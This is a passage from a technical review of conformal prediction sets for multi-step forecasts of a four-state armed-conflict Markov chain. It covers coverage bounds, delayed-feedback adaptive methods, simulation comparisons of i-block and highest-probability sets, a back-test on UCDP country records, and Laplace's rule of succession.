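where n is the number of complete scores and D is the span of data that each score uses, counted as the distance from its first observation to its last. The first term is the cost of learning how errors depend on the circumstance. The second is the cost of overlap. Since n/D is roughly the number of windows that fit side by side, overlapping windows do not remove the need for a long record.

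The span D also includes the data used to fit the model and scale the errors. If the forecaster refits the model on the latest L months and scales errors by their average over M months, D is M + L + 2h − 2. With 200 months, L = 60, M = 24 and h = 6, D is 94 and only 106 complete scores remain. The overlap term is √(94/106), or 0.94, so the bound is uninformative. A fixed model without scaling has a span of five, which reduces the term to 0.16. He and Yang prove that no calibration method can improve on their rate for every score with a given span, although some individual scores are easier to calibrate.

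In one simulation, the size of the errors depended on two circumstances and the target coverage was 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 89.8% of one-step outcomes overall, but 99.5% in the calmest region and 70.6% in the most variable. The weighted method covered between 89.3% and 90.0% in every region. Its joint coverage over ten steps was within 0.3 percentage points of the target in every region, and its typical width per step was 7.9, compared with 9.9 for a method with a Bonferroni correction. Coverage was less even on real data. For ten-hour forecasts of wind power, joint coverage was 90.4% overall but 84.3% in one region.

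The theorems assume that the circumstances have a probability density and that the scores have a continuous distribution, so they do not apply directly to a process with four states.

### Adaptive methods and delayed feedback

All these bounds assume that the process settles into stable long-run behaviour. Adaptive methods drop this assumption but provide a different guarantee. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, changes the working error rate αₜ after each forecast:

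αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With an 80% target and γ = 0.05, each success raises the working error rate by one percentage point, which makes later sets smaller, and each miss lowers it by four. If the rate falls below zero, the set contains every trajectory and cannot miss, and if it rises above one, the set is empty and must miss. The working rate therefore stays within narrow limits, which forces the long-run frequency of misses towards α. This argument applies to both intervals and sets of trajectories.

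The outcome of an h-step forecast is known only h steps later, so the updates use outdated information, as *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) points out. A miss may become clear sooner, once the observed months rule out every trajectory in the set, but a success takes all h months to confirm.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of h steps splits the method into h separate sequences, each updated once every h steps. If the working error rate starts at 0.2, the frequency of misses over N forecasts differs from 20% by at most

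h(0.8/γ + 1)/N.

With γ = 0.05 and 200 one-month forecasts, this is 0.085. For six-month forecasts it is 0.51, and reducing it to 0.085 would take 1,200 monthly forecasts, or 100 years. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2024) instead adjusts the error rate separately for each step ahead, with guarantees for each step and for the overall error rate. Users who need joint coverage can count the whole trajectory as a single success or miss.

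A correct long-run frequency does not give a probability for the next trajectory, since the misses could all occur at outbreaks of violence. Under further assumptions, El Halabi and Brandt also bound the error at a single time, but the bound grows with the amount of change during the delay. In the conflict chain, the influence of the starting state falls by about 87% in six months, so feedback on old forecasts can reveal slow changes in the process but little about the current month.

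### What coverage can be conditional on

A user ideally wants 80% coverage in exactly the present circumstances. When a circumstance varies continuously, such as a country's income per person, no useful method can guarantee such coverage for every possible process. He and Yang credit this result to Vovk (2013) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

The argument assumes a rule with this guarantee and takes a band around some income level so narrow that the past data almost certainly contain no case inside it. If the process is changed within the band so that one particular trajectory always follows, the data almost certainly look the same, so the rule returns the same set. The guarantee requires that set to contain that trajectory with probability 80%. The same is true for every trajectory, so with 64 possible six-month trajectories, the set must contain at least 51 on average, even when the true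 process is easy to predict. Conditioning on the entire history causes the same problem with discrete states, because a particular history of 200 months will practically never recur.

Approximate conditional coverage is possible if similar circumstances have similar futures. Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, prove that the coverage of their one-step intervals, conditional on the latest values, approaches the target as the record grows. They assume a smooth, positive density over all numerical values, so the result does not apply to a process with four states.

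When a process has only a few states, each state recurs exactly, so the forecaster does not need to assume smoothness. The forecaster can calculate a threshold from the windows that followed earlier visits to the current state, using only visits at least h months apart. In a Markov chain, these windows are independent draws from the distribution of what follows that state, apart from a small bias because the record ends on a fixed date. The i-block method can remove this bias if it compares only arrangements with the same current state.

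The number of separate visits to a state limits what the forecaster can guarantee. In a 200-month record of the conflict chain, the 36 or so months of war come in clusters and provide about ten separate six-month windows. Escalation occurs in about 20 months but provides about 13 windows, because its visits are more spread out. A 90% set needs at least nine windows to exclude anything, and both states usually have that many. A 95% set needs 19, and collecting that many for war would take about 29 years of data.

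## Simulations: measuring coverage and size when the truth is known

A coverage guarantee does not determine how large a method's sets will be. In a simulation, researchers generate histories and their continuations from a known process, so they can measure both coverage and size. Two studies have done this for sets of state sequences. Nettasinghe and colleagues simulated hidden Markov chains with two or three states, and Basarkar and colleagues simulated the four-state conflict chain.

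### Measuring coverage

Each run of a simulation generates T + h steps, builds a prediction set from the first T and checks whether the set contains the last h. Empirical coverage is the share of runs in which the set contains them. With N runs and a true coverage of c, the standard error of empirical coverage is √(c(1 − c)/N). For 500 runs this is 0.022 at 50% coverage, 0.018 at 80% and 0.010 at 95%, so 500 runs are too few to reliably distinguish a method that covers 80% from one that covers 78%.

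*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) rearranges this formula to find how many runs a study needs. A standard error of half a percentage point requires 6,400 runs at 80% coverage and 10,000 at 50%, which is the worst case. The paper also reviews published simulation studies and finds that only four of the 87 that reported their number of runs gave any reason for it.

A reliability curve plots empirical coverage against the target. Coverage equals the target on the diagonal and exceeds it above. Basarkar and colleagues draw one curve for each horizon from one to six months, with targets from 50% to 100% in steps of five points. Excluding the 100% target, this gives 60 points per method. Even if a method's coverage were exact, about three points would lie more than two standard errors from the diagonal.

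### Measuring size

The simplest measure of size is the average number of trajectories in the set. Dividing this average by the number of trajectories that can occur makes processes with different numbers of states easier to compare. The denominator matters, because 16 trajectories are 25% of the 64 six-month trajectories that can occur in the conflict chain but only 0.4% of all 4,096 sequences of states, including those that cannot occur.

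The natural benchmark for this share is the target coverage. *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) points out that the all-or-nothing rule described earlier has an expected size of 1 − α times the whole space. An 80% method is therefore informative only if its sets contain, on average, fewer than 80% of the possible trajectories.

Expected size also equals the sum of each candidate's chance of inclusion:

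E|C| = Σₓ P(x ∈ C).

This holds because the size of a set is a sum over the candidates, where each candidate adds 1 if the set includes it and 0 if not. In the earlier example with the history ABAABA, random tie-breaking always keeps three candidates and keeps the fourth with probability 80%, so the expected size is 3.8.

One of the candidates is the true trajectory, so the expected size of a prediction set is its coverage plus the expected number of false trajectories in the set. If two methods have the same coverage, any difference in their expected size comes from false trajectories. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) uses this relation to prove that, at fixed error rates, the classifier least likely to include each false label has the smallest expected set size.

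The relation also identifies the best score for exchangeable data. A prediction set includes the candidates that a hypothesis test does not reject, and the most powerful test is the most likely to reject a false candidate. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* shows that the optimal score is one divided by the conditional density of the outcome. No other method with valid coverage for all exchangeable distributions produces smaller sets on average, at any sample size. The theorem does not cover Markov chains, but it supports the earlier argument for scoring whole trajectories by their probability instead of using the published i-block score.

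*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2016) compares ten measures, including the average number of labels in a set, the average number of false labels, the average excess over one label and the share of sets with more than one label. The first exceeds the second by the coverage, so the two rank methods with equal coverage in the same way, and both favour scores based on the true conditional probabilities. The last two generally do not favour these scores when there are more than two labels. They ignore the first label in each set, so a set with one label scores the same as an empty one.

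### Comparing sizes at equal coverage

A method can produce small sets by missing the truth more often. According to *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024), comparisons of interval length can mislead unless the methods control coverage equally well. Conversely, a method that covers more than its target may look wasteful when it is not.

Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, separates the two effects. Excess volume compares a set with the smallest set that meets the target coverage, and shape loss compares it with the smallest set that has the same coverage as the original set. Ohn defines both measures for continuous outcomes, but they work the same way when size is the number of trajectories in the set.

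For example, in the earlier ranking of three-month trajectories from war by the published i-block score, the first six cover 93.3%. Only four trajectories are needed for 80% coverage, so the excess is two. But no smaller set covers 93.3%, so the shape loss is zero. The first five cover only 77.0%, and four well-chosen trajectories would cover more, so that set has a shape loss of one.

### Hidden chains with two or three states

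In the three-state simulation by Nettasinghe and colleagues, each state moves to one of the other two with probability 0.6, moves to the other with probability 0.3, and stays the same with probability 0.1. Histories are 60 to 180 steps long, and the forecaster has only noisy measurements of the next three states, which can form 27 sequences. The measurements are pure noise in one setting and match the true state 60% or 90% of the time in the others.

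Coverage was within 3 percentage points of the 80% target in every setting. With 1,000 runs per setting, 3 points is 2.4 standard errors, so deviations of this size are unsurprising across about 30 settings. The sets contained about 16 of the 27 possible sequences (60%) when the measurements were pure noise, and about four (15%) when the measurements were 90% accurate and the history had 180 steps.

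The 60% figure is better than the 80% benchmark but well above the minimum of 37%, which a forecaster who knew the transition matrix could achieve. With uninformative measurements, the probability of a sequence is a product of three numbers, each 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, and the ten most probable sequences, 37% of them all, have a total probability of 81%. When every transition was equally likely and the measurements were noise, the method needed about 80% of the sequences, as any method would, because all sequences were equally likely.

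The published version adds a two-state simulation with histories of 50, 100 or 200 steps, horizons of one to three steps and 500 runs per setting. The chance of staying in the same state ranged from 10% to 90%. Coverage was above 0.78 in almost all settings. With a 90% chance of staying, uninformative measurements, a history of 200 steps and a horizon of three, the sets held about 40% of the eight possible sequences, compared with a minimum of two sequences, or 25%.

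Coverage was only about 0.7 in one setting, where the horizon was one step, the state changed 90% of the time and the measurements were noise. The shortfall is more than five standard errors, so it is not due to chance. A difference between the code and the algorithm is a more likely explanation than the one Nettasinghe and colleagues suggest, which is that having only two candidates, combined with error in the estimated transition matrix, could have lowered coverage. Their theorem holds for any number of candidates and any quality of estimate.

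### The conflict chain

Basarkar and colleagues generated 200-month histories from the conflict chain and forecast the next one to six months. They measured coverage over 500 runs and the size of the prediction sets over 100 runs. In each run, they compared the i-block method with a highest-probability set based on the transition matrix estimated from the same history.

The i-block method's coverage was close to the target at every horizon. The highest-probability sets covered more than the target, especially at short horizons and low targets, but were still smaller than the i-block sets in 28 of the 30 combinations of horizon and target for which the study reports sizes. The table gives the average number of trajectories, out of 64, in the sets for six-month forecasts. The "known matrix" column gives the average size of the highest-probability set for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities,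 calculated directly and weighted by how often the chain is in each state.

| Target | i-block conformal | Highest-probability, estimated matrix | Highest-probability, known matrix | Ordinary conformal | Recency-weighted conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| 65% | 17.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| 75% | 24.5 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 33.2 | 36.1 |
| 85% | 35.5 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
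| 95% | 50.2 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 64.0 | 64.0 |

The i-block sets were 2.7 times as large as the estimated highest-probability sets at the 55% target and 1.5 times as large at 95%. At the 95% target, a false trajectory had on average a 78% chance of being in the i-block set and a 52% chance of being in the highest-probability set. The i-block sets contained 11.3 trajectories at the 55% target, about as many as the highest-probability sets contained at 75%. At the 85% target, the i-block sets were slightly larger than the highest-probability sets at 95%.

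Estimating the matrix made little difference in this simulation, because 200 months were enough to estimate it well on average. But at the 95% target, the estimated sets were smaller than the known-matrix sets, averaging 33.9 trajectories. If the current states occur in their long-run proportions, sets of that average size can cover at most about 94%. The estimated sets may therefore have fallen short of the target by a percentage point or more, though some of the difference in size could be chance. A one-point shortfall would be hard to detect with 500 runs.

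The i-block sets were larger on average than the highest-probability sets, and the gap grew with the horizon. At a 75% coverage target, the i-block sets averaged 1.5 states for one month, compared with 1.4 for the highest-probability sets. The averages were 4.0 and 2.7 trajectories for three months, and 24.5 and 10.4 for six months.

Basarkar and colleagues also plot the share of trajectories in each state in each month for one pair of six-month sets. In later months, the shares in the highest-probability set approach the chain's long-run distribution, while the i-block set is more varied. Basarkar and colleagues count this variety as an advantage of the conformal method. But the simulated chain loses most of its memory within about four months, so approaching the long-run distribution is correct. A larger set also looks more varied just because of its size. If a set contained all 64 trajectories,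 exactly a quarter of them would be in each state in month six, even though peace is far more likely than the other states.

### Why a 50% set can cover 80%

The excess coverage of the highest-probability set is easiest to understand for one-month forecasts. Each state has two possible successors, and the more likely one always has an estimated probability of at least 50%, so a set with a 50% target contains exactly one state. As calculated earlier, this set contains the true next state 80% of the time on average, mainly because long stretches of peace are easy to forecast. Basarkar and colleagues find about the same coverage in their simulation. An estimated matrix sometimes reverses the order of the two successors, mostly for de-escalation, but this lowers average coverage by only about 0.2 percentage points.

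The same reasoning gives the whole reliability curve for a forecaster who knows the matrix. As the target rises, the set must include both successors for more of the current states, so coverage increases in steps.

| Target | Current states that need both successors | Coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| Above 50%, up to 65.3% | escalation | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| Above 65.3%, up to 72.2% | escalation, de-escalation | 88.5% | 1.20 |
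| Above 72.2%, up to 89.5% | escalation, de-escalation, war | 93.5% | 1.38 |
| Above 89.5% | all four | 100% | 2.00 |

The simulated sizes follow these steps closely, at 1.04, 1.19, 1.36, 1.36 and 2.00 for targets of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The sizes at 75% and 85% are equal because both targets fall on the same step.

The two cases in which the i-block sets were smaller than the highest-probability sets were also one-month forecasts. At a 95% target, the i-block sets averaged 1.87 states and the highest-probability sets averaged 2.00. At a 55% target, the averages were 0.86 and 1.04. Neither comparison is at equal coverage, because the highest-probability sets always contained the true state at the 95% target and contained it more than 80% of the time at the 55% target. At an actual coverage of about 80%, the highest-probability set contains one state, while the i-block sets contain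 about 1.5 on average.

### Coverage after each state

Both studies report coverage averaged over all current states. For one-month forecasts, we can also calculate coverage for each current state. In a very long history, the shuffled arrangements contain each transition as often as the chain does, and these frequencies determine the chance that the i-block method includes each candidate. The table shows the results for an 80% target. The calculation breaks ties at random, as in the simulation, and uses the true transition matrix for the highest-probability set.

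| Current state | i-block coverage | i-block size | Highest-probability coverage | Highest-probability size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 87% | 1.59 | 89.5% | 1 |
| Escalation | 64% | 1.28 | 100% | 2 |
| War | 89% | 1.60 | 100% | 2 |
| De-escalation | 35% | 1.00 | 100% | 2 |
| Average | 80% | 1.50 | 93.5% | 1.38 |

The i-block method meets its guarantee exactly, but after a month of de-escalation its 80% set is wrong about two times in three. This happens because the method compares each candidate only with arrangements that end in the same state. After de-escalation, the most likely next state is peace, with a probability of 65%. But about 90% of arrangements that end in peace reach it from another month of peace, which is an even more probable transition. A move from de-escalation to peace therefore looks unusual, and the set leaves it out because its p is at most 0.105.

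The other candidate is a new outbreak of violence. The method compares it mainly with outbreaks that follow peace, which are more surprising, so it stays in the set. The forecast for a country in de-escalation therefore contains only the less likely outcome.

The calculation agrees reasonably well with the published simulation. It predicts average i-block sizes of 0.93, 1.15, 1.38, 1.62 and 1.87 for the five targets, and the simulated averages were 0.86, 1.23, 1.51, 1.61 and 1.87.

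Comparing only arrangements with the same current state would restore 80% coverage after every state, but it would make the method useless for one-month forecasts. All the remaining arrangements would contain the same final transition and have the same score, so the method would keep candidates at random. Calibrating on what followed earlier visits to the current state avoids this because it compares different outcomes.

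### Ordinary and recency-weighted conformal prediction

Basarkar and colleagues also tested two methods that do not use blocks. Both use the first 140 months to estimate how often each state occurs, then cut the remaining 60 months into consecutive windows of h months for calibration. A trajectory's score is minus the sum of the logarithms of its states' estimated frequencies. The ordinary method weights all windows equally, while the recency-weighted method multiplies a window's weight by 0.98 for each month of its age. Both methods exclude impossible trajectories.

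At the 95% target, both six-month sets contained all 64 trajectories. Any score would give this result, because sixty months provide only ten six-month windows and a 95% set needs at least 19 to exclude anything. With the weights, the ten windows count for only about six. At the 85% target, both methods exclude a candidate only if it scores higher than all ten windows, so both averages are 47.3.

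The score is also weak because it ignores transitions and the current state. Peace is the most common state, so it has the lowest score. In a one-month forecast with a 55% target and typical frequencies, the ordinary method accepts only peace. If the country is at war or in escalation, peace cannot come next, so the set is empty and certain to be wrong. The method's average coverage is still 62%, above the target.

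Both methods exceeded the target coverage at most targets and horizons, and Basarkar and colleagues conclude that ignoring the dependence between months can make sets unnecessarily large. The six-month results are consistent with this, since the i-block sets were smaller at every target. But at the 55% target and horizons of one to four months, the ordinary sets were smaller. The methods also differ in the score and the amount of calibration data, as well as in the use of blocks. A more informative comparison would use split conformal prediction with each window scored by its transition probabilities, which neither study tested.

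### Processes that are not Markov chains

Both studies generated their data from observed or hidden Markov chains, the case the i-block theorem covers. Their results therefore do not show how the method performs when the process has a longer memory or its transition probabilities change. The studies also favour the highest-probability set, because its model is of the right kind in every run on the conflict chain. The later simulations by Dai and colleagues use 1,000 data sets from each of several numerical processes, but these processes are also Markov, since the next value depends only on the current value and random noise. No published simulation appears to test sets of state sequences on a non-Markov process.

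The horizon would matter in such a test. In a long record of any stable process, the i-block comparisons reproduce the true frequencies of single transitions, so one-month forecasts keep their average coverage even if the process has a longer memory. Over two or more months, shuffling can join stretches that would rarely follow each other. Suppose a forecaster records only whether violence occurred in each month of the conflict chain and treats this two-state record as a Markov chain, although the next month depends on the last two. The same kind of long-history calculation then gives 83% coverage for two-month sets with an 80% target. The error is small in this example and coverage is above the target, but wars that become harder to end, or outbreak rates that drift over decades, would be more demanding tests.

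## Real records: forecasting armed conflict month by month

Real conflict records are a harder test than simulations, because nobody knows whether they follow a Markov chain or whether their transition probabilities stay constant for decades. Basarkar and colleagues applied the i-block conformal method and the highest-probability set to the histories of individual countries.

### From deaths to states

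The data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records deaths from organised violence worldwide. Basarkar and colleagues count deaths in conflicts where at least one side is a state. Their data cover 191 countries from January 1990 to July 2025. They reduce each country's monthly counts to the four states of the conflict chain. The first month of a record has no month before it, so they label it war if it has deaths and peace if it has none. For example, monthly deaths of 0, 0, 3, 12, 0, 0, 1, 0 become peace, peace, escalation, war, de-escalation, peace, escalation, de-escalation.

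Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, used the same four states. They expected forecasts from peace and war to be more stable because there are no direct moves between those two states. Each state also had only two successors, which simplified the estimation.

The states don't reflect the scale of the violence. A second consecutive month with deaths counts as war, whether one person died or thousands did. Small corrections to the death counts can also change the labels. If UCDP adds a single death to one month in a long peace, that month becomes escalation and the next becomes de-escalation. Labels for the most recent months could change in this way, because the annual data that the study cites end in 2024 and the 2025 figures are probably provisional.

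Basarkar and colleagues keep a country only if its record has at least five months in a state other than peace and is no more than 99% peace. The second condition excludes no additional countries, because no record is longer than 427 months and five months are 1.2% of 427. They also exclude Ukraine, which is at war in every month of its record. The fighting there began in 2014, so that record must start much later than 1990. After these exclusions, 86 countries remain.

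### The back-test

For the back-test, Basarkar and colleagues forecast the first one to six months of 2025 from each country's record up to December 2024. They repeat this for coverage targets from 50% to 100%. Empirical coverage is the share of the 86 countries whose actual trajectory is in the prediction set.

The i-block sets had coverage close to the target at every horizon. The highest-probability sets covered more than the target when the target was low, as in the simulation. For example, if a country stays at peace with probability 98% each month, the 50% set for six months contains only the sequence of six peaceful months and has 89% coverage.

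The i-block method avoids this excess by leaving continued peace out of the set at random. Most arrangements of a mostly peaceful country's history end in seven months of peace, so they tie with continued peace, and random tie-breaking decides whether it stays in. At a 50% target, the method would drop it about 44% of the time. This makes average coverage accurate, but few users would want a forecast for such a country that leaves out continued peace.

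At a target of 100%, the highest-probability sets missed some trajectories because each country's matrix gives zero probability to any transition absent from its own history. The i-block sets missed none, but at that target the method accepts almost every candidate. Its advantage is that it can also accept unseen transitions at lower targets. A forecaster could give the highest-probability sets the same ability by smoothing the estimates or combining them with data from other countries.

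The back-test is small. If its 86 countries are independent, the standard error of empirical coverage at an 80% target is √(0.8 × 0.2/86) = 0.043, so a method with true coverage of 75% could easily appear to cover 80%. All the results also come from one forecast date. The six horizons share the same months and the targets share the same countries, so the points on the reliability curves are not independent.

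The countries are also not independent, since wars cross borders and outside powers intervene in several conflicts at once. If the misses of any two countries had a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error would rise to about 0.10. The test year was also unusual. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that UCDP counted more conflicts in 2025 than in any other year on record, and about 244,600 deaths, the most since 1994. Coverage held up in such a year, which is encouraging, but results from several forecast dates would be much stronger evidence.

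### What average coverage can hide

The study does not report set sizes for the real data. It also does not report coverage separately for each current state, so average coverage across countries could be correct even if the sets usually failed when violence occurred.

Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, tested conformal intervals on a model from VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. The model predicts the number of conflict deaths in each country each month, and about 87% of these country-months from 2000 to 2022 had none. They randomly split the data into training, calibration and test sets 1,000 times. Standard conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 92% of all country-months, but 98% of those without deaths and only 52% of those with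 deaths.

To fix this, they divide the possible outcomes into bins, such as zero deaths and one or more deaths, and test each candidate value only against calibration errors from its own bin. This gave about 90% coverage both with and without deaths, but the intervals were wider. The random splits mix earlier and later months, so they test the method under conditions close to exchangeability. Randahl and colleagues report similar results when they split the data by time, though coverage was slightly low in the tails.

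The i-block method has a similar property, which Basarkar and colleagues do not mention. It compares each candidate only with arrangements that end in the same state, and the coverage proof holds for every such list of arrangements. If the process is a Markov chain, an 80% method therefore covers at least 80% of the trajectories that end in each of the four states, including war and peace. In the earlier calculation for one-month forecasts, i-block coverage ranged from 35% to 89% depending on the current state, but it is 80% whichever state comes next.

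This protects users against a method that reaches its average coverage while missing nearly every war. But this protection requires keeping many violent endings in the sets even when violence is unlikely, so the presence of a violent ending in a set does not mean that violence is likely.

### Forecasts for four countries

Basarkar and colleagues also used the complete records to forecast August 2025 to January 2026 with an 80% target. They present the forecasts for the Central African Republic, Myanmar, Ethiopia and Colombia, which they chose for their location and their different histories of prolonged, aborted and intermittent civil war.

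A composition chart summarises each set, with one bar per month divided by the share of trajectories in each state. The two methods give similar charts for the first few months and then diverge. The highest-probability sets move towards a fixed mixture of states, while the i-block sets contain more varied trajectories. The difference is largest for Ethiopia and the Central African Republic. Both were in conflict at the end of their records, but their estimated chains give conflict a fairly low probability six months later. Many trajectories in their i-block sets still end in conflict.

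The contrast is greater in a twelve-month forecast for the same two countries. Basarkar and colleagues read the highest-probability charts as showing a high likelihood of peace after a year, and the i-block charts as showing a "high chance of conflict". They conclude that the conformal sets better capture the true dynamics over long horizons.

### Why the charts do not show probabilities

A composition chart counts every trajectory in the set equally, however probable it is, so a large share of war states does not mean war is likely. The three-month forecast from peace in the four-state conflict chain shows how far that share can differ from the probability of war. Suppose that, for each possible final state, a forecaster takes the most probable trajectories until they cover 80% of the probability of ending in that state. This imitates the i-block method's coverage by final state.

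| State in month three | True probability | Trajectories in the set | Share in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 75% | 1 | 17% |
| Escalation | 10% | 1 | 17% |
| War | 8% | 2 | 33% |
| De-escalation | 6% | 2 | 33% |

Half of the chart shows months with deaths, although the true probability of such a month is only 19%. Peace gets a small share of the chart because one trajectory, three months of peace, accounts for 95% of the probability of ending in peace, so the set needs no other peaceful ending. The two trajectories that end in war have more similar probabilities, so the set needs both.

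Charts of highest-probability sets are misleading too. Starting from peace, the 80% set for the next three months contains only two sequences, peace-peace-peace and peace-peace-escalation. Escalation appears in one of the two, so the chart shows it with a 50% share in month three, although its true probability is 10%.

As in the simulation, larger sets also make the shares in the chart more equal. The charts for Ethiopia and the Central African Republic therefore cannot show whether conflict was likely or which method described it better. Weighting each trajectory by its estimated probability would give a chart of probabilities, but those probabilities would again depend on the model.

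If the process is a Markov chain, the highest-probability sets should move towards a fixed mixture. This movement would be a fault if, for example, long wars were harder to end than the chain implies, but then the i-block guarantee would not hold either, because it also relies on the Markov assumption.

Comparing the sets with what happened would be a better check. The study doesn't do this, although both forecast periods had ended by the time it appeared. Four countries would be too few for a firm conclusion, but the same forecasts for all 86 would provide a second test date. Twelve months may be too far ahead for either method to forecast reliably. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which forecasts deaths from recurring patterns in past violence, uses a six-month horizon because twelve months is probably beyond the limit of reliable prediction.

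### Sweden and the constant history

The exclusions remove the countries on which the two methods differ most. Sweden, for example, was at peace in all 420 months from January 1990 to December 2024. For the next six months, the highest-probability set contains only the trajectory of continued peace, while the i-block set contains dozens of trajectories, nearly all of which end in a state other than peace.

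This happens because the i-block method cuts the record at every month of peace when a candidate ends in peace, so the history provides hundreds of blocks. For example, one candidate has three months of peace, one of escalation, one of de-escalation and then peace. Its blocks have 423 distinct arrangements, and only six of them place the brief outbreak within the last seven months. The other 417 end in uninterrupted peace and have lower scores. The candidate's p is therefore at most 6/423, or 1.4%, and the method rejects it. The method rejects every other candidate that contains violence and ends in peace for the same reason.

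If a candidate ends in war, escalation or de-escalation, the history contains no earlier occurrence of that state, so all 420 months of peace belong to the opening piece, which cannot move. Any movable blocks lie within the six forecast months, so the method compares the candidate only with rearrangements of those six months. If the candidate is five months of peace followed by escalation, there is nothing to rearrange, so the p-value is the random number used to break ties, and the method keeps the candidate with probability 80%.

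Sixteen of the 64 possible trajectories from peace end in each state. The 48 that end outside peace form groups whose members are rearrangements of one another. With random tie-breaking, the method keeps 80% of each group on average, so the set contains about 38 of these trajectories. Continued peace is the only trajectory ending in peace that the set can include. The method drops it 20% of the time because all its blocks are identical, so all its arrangements tie. Counting ties in full would always keep it, but would also keep more of the other candidates.

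A longer history doesn't help, because additional months of peace only lengthen the opening piece. Basarkar and colleagues found similar i-block sets after six months of peace and after 420. This also follows from coverage by final state. If Sweden is at war in the sixth month, the method guarantees an 80% probability that the set includes the actual trajectory. A record without war doesn't show how wars develop there, so the method can meet this guarantee only by including 80% of all trajectories that end in war.

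The highest-probability set also does not depend on the length of the history, but for a different reason. Every observed transition is from peace to peace, so the estimated probability of staying at peace is 1 whether the history covers 6 months or 420.

Basarkar and colleagues count 105 countries out of 191 with such histories, meaning that peace takes up more than 99% of the record or that the record has fewer than five months without peace. The back-test therefore does not measure how either method performs in those 105 countries.

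### Laplace's rule of succession

Basarkar and colleagues compare forecasting armed conflict in Sweden to the old problem of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to David Hume and describes Pierre-Simon Laplace's answer. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, Laplace put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who understood the causes of days and seasons would be far more confident.

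These odds come from the rule of succession, which gives a probability of (T + 1)/(T + 2) for another success after T successes in T trials. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown probability of success and that all values of this probability between 0 and 1 are equally plausible at the start. If each month of peace in Sweden counts as a success, the probability that the next month is also peaceful is 421/422, so the chance of an outbreak that month is about 0.24%.

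For six months, the forecaster multiplies successive terms of the rule:

(T + 1)/(T + 2) × (T + 2)/(T + 3) × … × (T + 6)/(T + 7) = (T + 1)/(T + 7).

After six months of peace, the probability of six more is 7/13, or 54%, so an 80% set needs other trajectories as well. After 420 months, it is 421/427, or 98.6%, so the set needs only the trajectory of continued peace. Under this rule, an 80% set shrinks to one trajectory after 23 months of peace, a 95% set after 113 and a 99% set after 593.

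The result depends on the initial assumption. Martin and colleagues point out that Harold Jeffreys's assumption, also a standard choice, gives (T + ½)/(T + 1). For Sweden this halves the chance of an outbreak, to 0.12%. They object that two assumptions meant to express ignorance should not lead to different answers. They propose rating how compatible each possible success probability is with the data, without assuming a distribution for it beforehand. After ten successes in ten trials, their 95% range for the success probability is 0.733 to 1.

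For Sweden's 80% set, the choice hardly matters. If the monthly chance of an outbreak were 0.7%, a run of 420 peaceful months would have a probability of only about 5%. Even at that rate, six more months of peace would have a probability of 96%. As long as conditions stay the same, the single trajectory of six peaceful months is therefore a good 80% forecast, and the i-block set is far larger than necessary.

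### Attempts at a repair

Basarkar and colleagues try to fix the problem by adding an artificial month of peace after each candidate. Every extended sequence then ends in peace, so the algorithm always cuts at months of peace and can use the whole history. For Sweden, the set contains nine trajectories after six months but only continued peace after 420 months. The size of the set now reflects the amount of data, which it did not in the original method.

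They call this solution naive because the set now describes the next six months on the assumption that the seventh is peaceful. They can no longer guarantee its coverage, because the original proof requires the extended sequence to be the path the process actually takes. With the artificial month, this is true only if month seven is peaceful. In those cases, the argument for coverage by final state still gives at least 80%. The conflict chain is at peace in 62% of months, so this guarantees only 0.8 × 0.62, or about 50%, overall.

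The assumption also excludes the 32 of 64 trajectories that end in escalation or war, which are the cases that matter most. Under the state definitions, peace can follow only peace or de-escalation, so a peaceful seventh month means that the sixth had no deaths.

A simpler repair keeps nearly all of the original guarantee. The forecaster issues continued peace alone when a 420-month history contains nothing else, and uses the i-block method otherwise. The special rule fails only if a country stays at peace for the whole history and then leaves peace within six months. If the chance of remaining at peace is a each month, the probability of this is at most

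a⁴¹⁹(1 − a⁶).

This never exceeds 0.0053 for any a, so average coverage falls by at most about half a percentage point. Running the i-block method at a slightly higher target would make up the loss. With a six-month history, the same rule could lower coverage by as much as 28 percentage points, so it is suitable only for long records. It also does not help countries with one to four months of violence.

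However, the first outbreak in a peaceful country would then always fall outside the set. The original i-block set would usually contain it, but it would also contain most other violent trajectories and would be the same for every country with a constant history. Neither forecast could show that a particular country had become more dangerous, because that requires information besides past states.

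### VIEWS and the move to forecasts with uncertainty

VIEWS makes monthly forecasts using economic, political and geographical data, among other information. According to its *Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict* (2022), it began publishing in July 2018 with forecasts of whether any violence would occur, and later added predicted numbers of deaths.

These predictions are mainly single numbers. For 2026, PRIO published central estimates of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan. The estimate for Sudan had more than doubled within a month. The project's leader, Håvard Hegre, called the estimates "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties", but the published list includes no ranges.

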